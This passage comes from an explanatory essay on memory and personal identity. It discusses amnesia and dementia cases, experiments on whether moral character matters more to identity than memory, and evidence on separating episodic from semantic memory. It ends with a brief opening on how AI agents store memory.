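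Patients can also feel emotions more specific than general sadness or happiness. *Emotional memory for basic emotions in amnesia* (Stanciu, 2015) used short stories to produce anger, fear, sadness and happiness in 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people of similar age. In the sad story, a teenager's dog dies after he has already lost his parents and brother. After 30 minutes, one patient could say only, "The dog died." Yet the patients re-experienced all four emotions about as intensely as the healthy group did.

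Feinstein concludes from his results that a visit or phone call can cheer up someone with Alzheimer's disease even if she soon forgets it, and that neglect can leave her lonely without her knowing why. Guzmán-Vélez and her colleagues also recommend reassurance, dancing and games. This is sensible advice, but the film studies measured moods for only about half an hour, so they can't show that a morning visit still helps in the evening. Boswell's preferences are better evidence that kindness has a lasting effect. The carer's mood may matter too. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* quotes the finding that people with Alzheimer's tend to take on the emotions of those around them.

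Whether such good moods count as happiness depends partly on the definition. If happiness means judging that one's life is going well overall, people with severe dementia may be incapable of it. *Happiness, positive emotions, and subjective well-being in dementia* quotes this view but rejects it, arguing that people with moderate or even severe dementia can still feel happy.

### When patients fail to learn what pays

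Several experiments show that, despite Boswell's results, not everyone with amnesia can learn from rewards and punishments. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay less and come out ahead. The wins and losses are hard to keep track of, so players seem to rely partly on a feeling about which decks are good. Turnbull reports that S.L., who played once a week for three weeks, learned to choose well. But in 2009 Rupa Gupta and colleagues tested five people with amnesia from hippocampal damage, and none of them came to prefer the good decks.

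The gambling task is complicated, so patients could fail it for many reasons. Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*, used a simpler one. People saw cartoon players in patterned jumpsuits and guessed whether each would win a dollar. Some players won 75 percent of the time and others only 25 percent. Healthy people learned which players usually won, but patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes did not, even when the damage seemed limited to the hippocampus. Further tests ruled out two explanations for this failure, that patients had trouble telling the patterns apart and that they had too many players to remember.

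Palombo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which amnesic patients learned normally from feedback that came without money or other rewards. They also cite an experiment by Ramona Hopkins and others in which patients had to learn which ice cream each Mr. Potato Head character liked, and heard coins drop into a tip jar when they were right. The patients did badly, but they had to combine several features of each face, which people with amnesia find difficult anyway.

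It is unclear why Boswell succeeded where Palombo's patients failed. The good guy was kind to Boswell every time, whereas a "winning" player lost one time in four. Boswell also spent more time with the people who helped or annoyed him, while Palombo's patients saw each player for a few seconds and watched somebody else win a dollar. Without the hippocampus, people may learn more easily from strong and consistent treatment. Researchers could test this by introducing patients to someone who is kind only three times out of four.

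### Mr. B. and the two-second memory

The German psychiatrist Gustav Störring believed he had found a man who retained nothing for more than two seconds. Such a man would be ideal for studying feelings that outlast the events behind them. Franz Breundl, known as Mr. B., suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1926 at the iron foundry where he worked. According to Zangwill's *The Grünthal-Störring Case of Amnesic Syndrome* (1967), doctors in Würzburg diagnosed severe organic amnesia, which is caused by physical damage to the brain. Störring and his colleague Ernst Grünthal examined Mr. B. for years. *Remembering Mr B* (Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum, 2014) discusses what the case could mean for theories of the self and personal identity.

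Other doctors doubted the diagnosis. Washington University in St. Louis' *Man with two-second memory subject of scholarly debate* (2010) reports that some suspected him of faking, while others thought he had a psychiatric reaction to the poisoning or pointed out that his brain showed no visible damage. Doctors examined him again in the 1950s and still disagreed about whether his amnesia was organic or hysterical. The title of a 1954 paper describes him as insured against accidents, which might have given him a motive to exaggerate but doesn't prove that he did.

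The reported memory span of two seconds is also hard to reconcile with other cases of amnesia. K.C. could keep track of a hand of bridge, but with a two-second span, Mr. B. would have forgotten the beginning of a long question before he heard the end.

This dispute matters because psychiatric amnesia can block access to memories that the brain has stored. If Mr. B. stayed upset for an hour after hearing bad news, his brain might still have stored the memory of the news, and he might have been unable or unwilling to report it. His case therefore can't show that a feeling survives when the memory behind it is gone. Boswell's case is much stronger evidence because his brain damage is not in doubt.

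### Are feelings without reasons still one's own?

Boswell had a good reason to prefer the good guy, though he couldn't say what it was. Healthy people are often in a similar position. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* describes research showing that people usually form an impression of someone as they go along and don't need to recall the details behind it. They can be very sure of these impressions and even vote based on them. A woman may trust her dentist after 20 years even if she can describe no more than two appointments. If her trust is her own, Boswell's preference seems to be his own too. On the psychological-continuity view, the preference also causally connects him to the man who met the good guy the week before.

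The case against treating Boswell's preference as an expression of who he was is that he couldn't examine or correct it. The woman who played the bad guy was rude only because she was following instructions. A healthy volunteer who learned this would probably forgive her. Boswell didn't remember her rudeness, and he would soon have forgotten the explanation. Damasio describes his flinch in the hallway as "isolated, disconnected, and thus unmotivated". If a feeling expresses a person only when he can endorse it after considering the reasons, Boswell's did not express him.

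This objection seems too strict. Many people still dislike a former boss after learning that she was following orders, and nobody concludes that the dislike belongs to someone else. Boswell lacked a quick way to change his mind. He might have come to like the woman if she had been kind to him for several weeks.

The objection is more convincing for moods. One clip in the Alzheimer's study shows a mother in a concentration camp choosing which of her children to keep. Nearly anyone would be sad after watching it, so the sadness reveals little about the particular patient. A patient may also mistake the cause of her sadness and decide that her daughter upset her, when it was a film. Conditioned reactions also reveal little about character, since almost anyone can learn to sweat when shown a particular slide.

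A preference for kind people is just as common, so it doesn't distinguish Boswell. But the people he went to for coffee depended on how they had treated him, and someone with a different history in the same building would have gone to others. In that respect, his preferences were his own in a way that a mood caused by a film is not.

None of this gave Boswell a sense of having a past. He liked the good guy but had no idea that they had ever met. The patient who had to find out why she was sad came a little closer, because she assumed that something had caused her sadness. But she was inferring this from present evidence and did not know what had happened.

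People can still have obligations to someone with amnesia because of how they treated him, even if he has forgotten it. If Martin is cold towards Elena a month after she shouted at him, she would be wrong to dismiss his coldness as a symptom of his amnesia, since she gave him a reason to avoid her. She owes him an apology even though he can't remember what it is for. He will forget the apology too, so she will probably do more good by being kind to him every day.

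## Whether moral character matters more than memory

Friends of someone with amnesia have to get used to a person who forgets what they did together, but Phineas Gage's friends had to get used to a change in his character. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his brain while he was building a railway. He had been mild-mannered and responsible, but he became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Psychologists have since tested whether a change like his makes someone seem like a different person more than memory loss does.

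### Transplants, pills and old friends

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans to read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car crash. In one version he thinks and acts as before. In each of the other four, he has lost either his ability to recognize objects, all his desires, his memories from before the crash, or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

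The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was neutral, people leaned slightly towards saying that the man with amnesia was still Jim and that the man without a conscience was not.

Amnesia may have affected participants' judgments of identity partly because they assumed it changed Jim's character. One participant reasoned that Jim "would have a different character/personality" without everything he had learned growing up, although the story said that he otherwise thought and acted as before. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* proposes more generally that a feature matters more to identity if people believe it causes many of a person's other features.

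In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits such as shyness 52, desires 40 and memories 39. But the average for memories combines several kinds:

| What the pill removes | Kind of memory | Change to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Traumatic memories | Episodic | 66% |
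| Cherished memories of time with parents | Episodic | 53% |
| Knowledge of math | Semantic | 45% |
| Knowing how to play the piano | Procedural | 30% |
| Memories of commuting to work | Episodic | 22% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | Procedural | 20% |

The three items about events average 47 percent, which is closer to the moral traits but still below them. Strohminger and Nichols think memories matter to identity mainly when they bear on relationships. For example, losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69 percent, compared with 19 percent for celebrities.

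A later experiment is more convincing because it tested ordinary changes rather than the extreme case of a man with no conscience. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much different changes would affect the friend's "true self." They rated every moral change higher than any other kind of change. Becoming rude scored 66 percent, while fading childhood memories scored 49 percent.

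Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols reported in 2016 that moral change, good or bad, disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss or altered agency did. *Investigating the Moral Self*, which summarizes their result, adds that people with more psychopathic traits placed less extra weight on morality, or none. Feldman and Wong (2025) replicated the 2014 findings in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*.

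### Relatives of people with dementia

Judgments about imagined patients may not hold for real ones. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore recruited 248 people from online support groups, mostly patients' spouses. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or uncaring, and 114 had Alzheimer's disease. The other 58, who served as a comparison group, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

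The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. Of these, Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 most related to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, and the 15 least related, such as creativity and sociability. Four questions, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, measured perceived identity.

| | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
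|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| How deep the changes are (0 to 100) | 54 | 75 | 81 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so overall severity can't explain why identity scores differed. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each symptom predicted a loss of perceived identity with the others held constant. Relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported, on average, 0.73 standard deviations more identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15. Amnesia (−0.03), change in traits less related to morality, depression and movement problems did not reliably predict identity change.

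The result for memory is less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone. The estimated effect was 0.52 for moral change and 0.28 for memory loss. An effect as large as the one for memory would appear by chance about one time in ten if memory made no difference, so it was not statistically significant. But with only 114 patients, a moderate effect of memory remains quite possible. The analysis also combined memory for events, facts and word meanings into one score. When Strohminger and Nichols entered the memory symptoms separately, none had a reliable effect.

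Another reason for caution is that the same relative rated both the patient's morals and his identity. A woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge him less loyal because of that feeling. Independent ratings of the patients' behaviour would help to rule this out.

### One changed person or two people?

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many such experiments confuse similarity with numerical identity. They imagine Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs stores and kicks dogs. People may well say he is not the same person, meaning that he has changed enormously rather than that he has ceased to exist.

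Two experiments in *One—But Not the Same*, by Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, strongly support this objection. The second reused the story of Jim's transplant with slight changes. People again agreed less that the patient was "still Jim" if he had no memories or no conscience, although this time the difference between those two conditions was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked how many people the story described, apart from the doctors. Ninety-one percent of those who read about memory loss and 93 percent of those who read about the missing conscience answered "one."

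Some readers may simply have counted the bodies in the story. But in the other experiment, about a man called Phineas whose character changes after an accident, people also strongly agreed that the man after the accident originally had the opposite character. That makes sense only if they thought the story was about one man throughout.

The distinction between "the same individual" and "the same in kind" also affects evidence about memory. Lithuanian has a separate phrase for each. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) reports that Lithuanians were more willing to call someone the same person after memory loss when researchers made clear which sense they meant.

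Everett and colleagues nevertheless think the moral experiments reveal something about numerical identity. They reason that people should feel less obliged to someone they believe has replaced a loved one. In their first study, 290 Americans imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them (the "partner"). Both patients then needed an injection to live, but there was only enough for one.

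| What both patients had lost | "Neither is my partner" | Would save neither |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 7% |
| Their memories | 32% | 5% |
| Their moral conscience | 40% | 23% |

These numbers don't fit the argument very well. Memory loss made more people say that neither patient was their partner, but it didn't make them less willing to save a patient. People may have refused to save patients without a conscience because such patients seemed dangerous, whoever they were. In a second study about caring for a patient at home, identity ratings no longer differed reliably between the three conditions.

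What families say also fits Starmans and Bloom's reading. In *Defining the symptoms of personality and behaviour changes in brain tumour patients*, a psychologist says of carers whose kind relative has become harsh that "the person's still alive, but they're grieving the person they love". Carers interviewed in Lima, Peru, for *Navigating dementia care* spoke of "a different person". One said that her husband had always been a gentleman and then "changed completely", which implies that he was her husband before and after.

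Urminsky and Bartels reply that most people don't typically think only about numerical identity. That is probably true, so the experiments measure something important even if Starmans and Bloom are right. In *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, Strohminger (2018) argues that people perceive identity mainly to keep track of moral agents, not to tell individuals apart. If so, that would explain why people can say "he's not the same person" about someone they still count as one individual.

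Even complete agreement among ordinary people might not settle what numerical identity is. Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, defends the view that how we think of the self partly determines what the self is. On that view, such agreement would at least be relevant. Someone who thinks identity depends on the living body would reject that view.

### Changing for the better

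When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they consider whether his character improved or worsened, not only how much it changed. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that a kind man who became cruel seemed more like a different person than a cruel man who became kind. Schwenkler and colleagues confirmed this in their experiment about Phineas. On a scale from 1 (one man who changed) to 7 (a different man), people averaged 2.7 when Phineas improved and 3.3 when he got worse.

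In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) draw a stronger conclusion from this. They argue that people believe everyone has a morally good essence. People would therefore see a cruel man who becomes kind as having "found himself", and a kind man who becomes cruel as having lost what made him who he was. They report that this belief, rather than judgments of similarity, statistically explained people's answers about identity, and that it appears in several cultures.

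In their rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people see goodness as central to a person, but deny that people think someone who loses it ceases to exist. The ratings of Phineas support them, because even when he became cruel, people on average leaned towards seeing him as one man who had changed.

In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, the philosopher Vilius Dranseika suggests that moral decline seems like a bigger change than moral improvement because people expect character to improve with age. He tried to test this, but people rated both changes as so large that any difference would have been hard to see. Tobia thinks expectations may matter beyond morality. For example, a toddler who grows into an eloquent adult seems to be the same person, but an eloquent adult who ends up speaking in two-word sentences may not.

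*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) confirmed that people think good changes reflect a person's true self more than bad changes do. The effect was about half as large as in the original 2014 study, according to the replication atlas kept by FORRT, which promotes reproducible research.

### How it seems to the patient

Relatives can't tell us whether a patient feels that he has gone on existing. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that philosophers may have overrated memory because they were thinking about their own lives. Someone who lost all his memories of events might feel unmoored, even if his friends still recognized most of what they loved about him.

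Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2015) asked people about changes to themselves. Losing memories and giving up widely shared moral beliefs, such as that murder is wrong, both mattered more than changes in preferences or in controversial moral beliefs. Memory therefore seems to matter more when people judge their own identity than when they judge someone else's, although these were healthy people imagining a loss.

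Real patients and their families can disagree in either direction about whether the patient has changed. K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease who described her old personality, apparently didn't notice a change that her family found dramatic. Clive Wearing kept feeling that he had just woken up for the first time, yet he seemed himself to his wife when he made music.

### What K.C.'s case can decide

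The same accident erased K.C.'s memory of events and made him a much quieter man, but his personality changed mostly in nonmoral ways, so his case can still help test whether moral character matters more than memory. The traits he most visibly lost, sociability, energy and adventurousness, are among the 15 that had no effect on perceived identity in the study of relatives. He kept his courtesy, and nobody describes him as becoming dishonest or cruel. If moral character matters most, his family should have seen him as largely the same person.

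His apathy complicates this prediction. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed frontotemporal dementia separately, they counted apathy as a moral symptom, along with antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy. A man who rarely starts a conversation may seem uncaring, even if he is kind whenever people speak to him.

K.C. had both amnesia and an altered personality. If researchers had asked his mother whether he was still the same person underneath and she had said "completely", her answer would have been good evidence that a person can keep his identity in his family's eyes without remembering a single event. If she had said "not at all", nobody could have told whether the amnesia or the personality change was responsible. D.A. would have been a better test of memory loss alone, because he stayed warm and funny despite severe amnesia.

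### Is character a kind of memory?

Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues and vices by practising them. A woman who has told the truth for 40 years may now do it without thinking, much as she rides a bicycle. If "memory" means any lasting effect of experience, her honesty is partly memory, and so was Boswell's preference for people who had been kind to him. Under that definition, the experiments compare memory of events with other lasting effects of experience, so someone who believes that memory carries identity could accept every result.

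Anyone who ties identity to a memory system would still have to explain why some learned habits matter so much more than others. In the pill experiment, losing one's politeness scored 56 percent and forgetting how to ride a bike scored 20 percent, though people learn both through practice. Observers seem to judge a habit by how it affects other people, not by which memory system stores it.

Character also depends on more than what a person has learned. In the symposium on Tobia's work, the philosopher Katrina Sifferd describes a man in his forties who began to show paedophilic behaviour, although he knew it was wrong. Doctors found a tumour in his orbitofrontal cortex. The behaviour stopped after they removed it and returned when the tumour grew back. Surgery restored his restraint without any relearning, so the tumour had probably interfered with his self-control rather than erased his values.

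Researchers would need to know whether something similar happens in frontotemporal dementia before they could call a patient's change of character a loss of memory. Relatives' ratings can't show this, because a husband who no longer understands why lying is wrong may lie as often as one who understands but can't stop himself.

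## Whether episodic and semantic memory are separate enough

Much of the evidence from amnesia depends on sorting what patients say into remembered events and known facts. K.C. knew that his brother had drowned but could recall nothing of the circumstances, so researchers attributed his knowledge to semantic memory and the gap to the loss of episodic memory. If these are not separate kinds of memory, some of the conclusions about identity may be wrong.

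Episodic and semantic memory would be clearly separate if they contained different information, felt different to the person remembering, relied on different parts of the brain, and could each survive brain damage that destroyed the other.

### Between an event and a fact

Tulving's 1972 version of the distinction relied on episodic memories recording a time, a place and oneself. But Klein (2013) points out in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations occurring at retrieval* that facts can contain all three. Many people know that John Lennon was born in Liverpool on October 9, 1940, though they don't remember learning it. A woman who knows when and where she was born knows a fact that includes a time, a place and herself. J.V. likewise relearned when and where events in his life had happened, but still didn't remember them.

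In 2012 Louis Renoult and colleagues argued that personal semantics may be a third kind of memory, between episodic and semantic memory. It includes knowledge of facts about one's life, such as having a sister in Leeds, and of one's traits, such as being impatient. It also includes concepts with personal associations. The word "Chernobyl" may mean more to someone than to most people because it reminds them of the evening they heard the news. Memories of repeated events count too. Someone may remember Sunday lunch at their grandmother's, and picture the tablecloth and their uncle carving, without being able to pick out any one Sunday.

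Carla's memory of the lunches is the hardest to classify. It isn't about one occasion, so it doesn't meet Tulving's 1972 definition of an episodic memory, but it may feel much more like returning to her grandmother's house than like knowing her sister's address. Renoult and colleagues found that the brain activity linked to personal semantics could resemble the activity for general knowledge, the activity for events, or neither, depending on what researchers had counted as personal semantics.

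Amnesia also affects some personal facts more than others. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe another study by Grilli and Verfaellie of the facts people with amnesia give about themselves. The patients gave fewer facts close to a particular experience, such as "I was in New York in September", than healthy people did, but just as many facts like "I have a son". So it matters which kind of facts a patient uses when he describes himself without recalling any event.

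Memories can also change from one kind towards the other. Details specific to an event usually fade faster than its general outline, so memories become less episodic with time, as Fisher (2025) notes in *Scrambled Narratives and Changes in Memory Composition Over Time*. People fill the gaps with general knowledge, so their memory of an event is often only partly a record of it. In an example from Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, someone who can't remember last Wednesday's breakfast may confidently name what she usually eats.

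### Does the difference arise only at recall?

By 1985 Tulving had come to define episodic memory by autonoetic awareness, the sense of re-living one's own past. Klein thinks this works much better than the 1972 definition, but he asks whether the awareness is part of the stored memory or is added only when someone recalls it.

Klein favours the second answer. He thinks the brain stores content, some of which includes a time and place, without separating it into episodic and semantic memories. When the content comes to mind, a separate process can add the feeling of re-living it, which makes the memory episodic. Otherwise, the person only knows about the event, though she can still work out that it must have happened to her.

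Klein's main evidence is R.B., whose sense of owning his old memories returned after some months. If the remembered scenes stayed the same throughout, the sense of ownership was not part of what R.B.'s brain had stored. Klein adds that his theory is simpler because it needs only one store of content, while the usual theory needs two. He accepts that R.B. might have been making inferences from semantic memory, but regards that as the more complicated explanation.

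Klein's theory explains R.B. better than it explains K.C. When K.C. looked at a photograph of himself adjusting a machine, he had no idea what he was doing in it, so he wasn't recalling a scene that felt foreign. Restoring the feeling of re-living would have helped him only if the content was still there. Klein could answer that damage destroys the content of single events more easily than the content of well-practised facts, and he discusses a theory by Gianfranco Dalla Barba in which memories of unique events are less stable. But that would mean K.C. lost one sort of content and kept much of another, which restores part of the distinction Klein wanted to remove.

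The experience of re-living an event doesn't sharply separate episodic from semantic memory either, since a person could re-experience the images of an event without the emotions, or the reverse. Researchers also have to rely on patients to report whether they re-live events, which is hard when a patient has never remembered any other way or has forgotten what re-living was like.

### Recalling a logo in a scanner

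If episodic and semantic memory use different brain systems, imaging should show different regions active during each. Earlier studies mostly found large overlaps, but their tasks often differed in ways other than the type of memory, or let people answer from a sense of familiarity. In *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026) made their two tasks as similar as they could.

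Participants saw a company logo and tried to recall the brand name paired with it. In the semantic task, this was the real brand, and the researchers chose logos of which a typical person would know about half. In the episodic task, participants first studied logos paired with the names of different brands, then tried to recall those pairings. The researchers compared brain activity during successful and failed recall. This removes much of what the tasks have in common, such as looking at a logo and trying to think of a name.

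Tibon and colleagues predicted that success in the episodic task would produce a larger effect in brain regions associated with events, and success in the semantic task a larger effect in regions associated with knowledge. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, how many times better one hypothesis predicts the results than another, and decided in advance to treat a factor above 10 as conclusive. In the data from 36 people, the Bayes factor was about 13 in favour of no difference. They also analysed detailed patterns of activity, which may reflect what people are recalling, and found a factor of about 23 in favour of no difference.

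Among 120 pairs of smaller regions, only two showed the predicted crossover after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both pairs included an area at the front right of the brain that may help people check their answers, whatever they are remembering.

The result is strong evidence that recalling these two kinds of pairing uses very similar brain activity, but weaker evidence about memory in general. A scanner shows which regions are active, but not whether the person could remember without them. For example, a man naming the capital of Italy may think of his honeymoon in Rome, and this may activate his hippocampus even though he would have known the answer anyway. Tibon and colleagues doubt that this fully explains their result, because such a memory could not by itself produce the right answer in their tasks. They take more seriously the possibility that the brain stores events and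 facts differently but retrieves them in the same way, since they scanned people only during retrieval. Their scanning method may also have made activity in the hippocampus harder to detect.

The experiment may also have compared new facts with old ones, a concern that goes back to Tulving's complaint about word lists. Learning that one company's logo goes with another company's name is an event of sorts, but a person can recall the pairing without re-living the moment she learned it. Participants said they recalled many details on about four-fifths of the trials in each task, but recalling details isn't the same as re-living the moment.

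Tanguay and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to everyday memory in *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic, and episodic memory*. They scanned 48 people who were judging statements about general facts, facts about their own lives, repeated events and unique events. All four used a common set of brain regions, but to different extents. This fits a continuum from general facts to unique events better than it fits two separate systems.

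### K.C. and a patient who was losing words

The best evidence for two kinds of memory comes from patients. In 2001 Robyn Westmacott and colleagues compared K.C. with E.L., who had semantic dementia, by showing them family photographs from different periods. Photographs test people with this disease better than questionnaires, which depend on vocabulary. E.L. was losing the meanings of words but could still recall events in the photographs, including some from long ago. K.C., who had kept his vocabulary, could not recall the events from any period.

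K.C. did better on words and E.L. did better on events. This is the crossover Shallice required, so the old objection that remembering an event is simply harder than knowing a fact can't explain the result.

The crossover may not be due to the difference between events and facts, because the tests for each usually differ in other ways too. In a study of Alzheimer's disease that Tibon and colleagues describe, the episodic tests included recalling a story, recognizing faces and reproducing a complicated drawing, while the semantic tests included naming pictures and listing members of a category. A patient who has trouble learning anything new will fail the episodic tests but may pass the semantic ones because he learned the answers decades ago. That may be true of some people with Alzheimer's disease, but it can't fully explain the case of K.C., who had also lost his memory of events from childhood.

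Semantic dementia also shows how much the two kinds of memory help each other. In 2000 Kim Graham and colleagues showed patients pictures of objects, some of which they no longer understood. Patients could later recognize even those objects if the picture was identical. But if they had seen one telephone and the test showed another, they recognized it only if they still knew what a telephone was. In 2004 Westmacott's group found that personal memories also help semantic memory. People with semantic dementia, like healthy people, did better with famous names that had personal memories attached, but people with amnesia did not.

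Tulving's later theory allowed for some of this dependence. According to Elward and Vargha-Khadem, he thought information had to pass through the semantic system before it could enter the episodic one, so a person could learn facts without forming memories of events, but not the reverse. That theory doesn't easily explain the patients who recognized pictures of objects they didn't understand, since they remembered what they saw without knowing its meaning. But they had trouble when the picture changed, so meaning seems necessary for much of what we ordinarily expect from a memory of an event.

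### Jon and the broken lift

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, from injuries at birth, at four and at nine. They forgot the events of everyday life, but they went to mainstream schools, and their speech, reading and knowledge of facts were low average to average. Vargha-Khadem proposed that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not to learn facts.

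Later research found the same pattern in a larger group of 18 people with developmental amnesia. Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that the group's average IQ was 95 and its average memory score was 61, on scales where 100 is normal. The participants did very well on tests of word meanings but badly on everyday tasks such as remembering a short route or delivering a message.

Jon, whose hippocampi were damaged around the time of his birth, often travels to the laboratory in London by underground and takes the lift up from the platform. One day the lift was broken and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He knew what he usually does, and had learned it without remembering the separate journeys.

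Squire and Zola (1998), in *Episodic Memory, Semantic Memory, and Amnesia*, argued the opposite, that both kinds of memory depend on the same structures in and around the medial temporal lobes. They argued that the children might have had enough memory for events left to learn facts at school. They allowed that one kind of memory might be more impaired than the other in patients who also have severe frontal lobe damage. That could apply to K.C., whose left frontal lobe was also damaged. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) sided with Vargha-Khadem and urged researchers to take her idea seriously.

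Squire and Zola were right that some memory for events remained. Jon remembers a few events, and his hippocampus was more active when he thought about those than when he thought about events he only knew had happened. In the group of 18, the hippocampus was 28 to 62 percent smaller than normal, and K.C. had lost far more of his.

Repetition is an even bigger problem for Vargha-Khadem's proposal. A child hears that Paris is the capital of France dozens of times but has only one seventh birthday party. A single memory system that learned slowly would retain the fact and lose the party. Jon does learn slowly. In one study, eight university students needed about three attempts to learn a set of new facts reliably, while Jon, who started with slightly better general knowledge, recalled only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later, he recalled 33 percent of the facts from the most recent session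 and the students recalled 41 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the students' early advantage had disappeared, perhaps because it had come from remembering the lesson itself.

Slow learning doesn't explain all of Jon's results. After watching old newsreels only once, he could pick out the right details from a list about as well as the two people he was compared with, though he recalled far fewer of them unaided. He seems to have trouble recalling things, including facts he has recently learned. This suggests a division between recall and recognition that only partly matches the one between events and facts.

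Adults with hippocampal damage have more trouble with facts than Jon does. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a patient whose brain was deprived of oxygen at age 40. The patient's older knowledge was close to normal, but they did badly on words and famous people that became known after the injury. Young children's brains may reorganize after injury in a way that adult brains can't.

Even old facts may be harder to retrieve without a working hippocampus. *Hippocampal contributions to semantic memory retrieval* (2025) tested people during transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that usually passes within a day. The patients listed fewer words during the attack than after they recovered, and the drop was no smaller in well-practised categories than in those meant to bring a familiar place to mind. But people may also be frightened and unable to concentrate during an attack, so memory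 loss may not explain the whole drop.

### K.C. tells a fairy tale

K.C.'s case separates episodic from semantic memory less clearly than the comparison with E.L. suggests. In 2009 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues asked him to tell well-known fairy tales and Bible stories, and he gave much less detail than healthy people did. Knowing these stories doesn't require remembering a personal experience, so if K.C. had lost only episodic memory, he should have been able to tell them as well as anyone.

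He might have known the outline of a story but had trouble producing the details, or he might have had the details but been unable to connect them. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* tested these explanations by asking people with amnesia to tell a story from a children's picture book. The pictures supplied the details, so they had to remember very little, and they constructed the narrative normally. This suggests that the difficulty is in producing details from memory.

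Difficulty building scenes, as in Hassabis and Maguire's patients, could also be responsible. Picturing the cottage and the wolf in the bed helps a person tell a fairy tale well. If the hippocampus mainly builds scenes, amnesia should affect detailed stories of every kind and spare facts that need no scene, such as an address. K.C. mostly fits this pattern, but his injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, and the other damage could also have caused him to lose details of fairy tales.

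If that explanation is right, "episodic amnesia" is a slightly misleading name for his condition, because he lost not only his memory of past events but also some of his ability to fill in the details of anything complicated he knew.

### Which arguments about identity survive

Craver's argument still holds. It requires that K.C. lost the ability to recall events while keeping many other connections to his earlier life, and he did. It doesn't matter whether his chess, his sense of humour and his knowledge of his family belong to one memory system or several. Reclassifying some borderline memories also makes little difference. Anna, in the earlier example, kept 900 connections after losing her remembered events. If we count 50 of those as memories of repeated events, which she would also have lost, she still keeps 850, far above Parfit's threshold of 500.

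The finding that people can know their own traits without recalling events also holds if episodic and semantic memory are not fully separate. K.C. could describe himself without recalling events, whether or not we call the source of that description "semantic memory."

The claim that one memory store is the seat of the self needs far more evidence. The store has to exist, and a patient who loses it and little else has to lose the self too. K.C. can't provide this evidence, because he also lost facts and part of his personality. If Klein is right about recall, there is no episodic store. A defender could say instead that the self depends on re-living the past. That claim can still be tested, but it is about what a person can do with a memory, so a record of the event would not be enough.

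Two other conclusions fail, or need rewording, if events and facts differ only in degree:

- K.C. would not show what a person is like with semantic memory and no episodic memory. He would show what happens to someone who loses nearly everything at one end of a range and some of what lies further along.
- The amnesic men whose sense of persisting through time was close to normal would not show that facts alone can support it. They might have relied on repeated events, such as years of driving to the same job, which are neither plain facts nor single episodes.

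A gradual boundary between episodic and semantic memory would be most damaging to the memory criterion of numerical identity. Suppose a woman remembers her first day at school vividly at 20, can still picture the classroom at 50, and at 80 knows only that she cried and that her teacher wore green. If remembering gradually turns into knowing, there may be no day on which she stops remembering. But the strict criterion requires such a day, because it says she either is or isn't the same individual as that child. Overlapping chains of memory can connect her to the child through the years between, but the difficulty remains because each link may itself be part remembering and part knowing. Parfit can accept a gradual change more easily, because he thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees.

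## How AI agents store events, facts and skills

Builders of AI agents choose how to separate events, facts and skills. For example, they can keep a record of past conversations in one file, a list of facts in another and instructions for common tasks in a third. In humans, psychologists have to infer the boundary between memory for events and knowledge of facts by studying injured patients.

### What an agent does before it answers

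The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model is "stateless", meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next. If a user gives her name and the next input doesn't include that message, the model no longer has her name. To remember anything beyond its training, an agent needs a program that saves text and later puts part of it back into the model's input.

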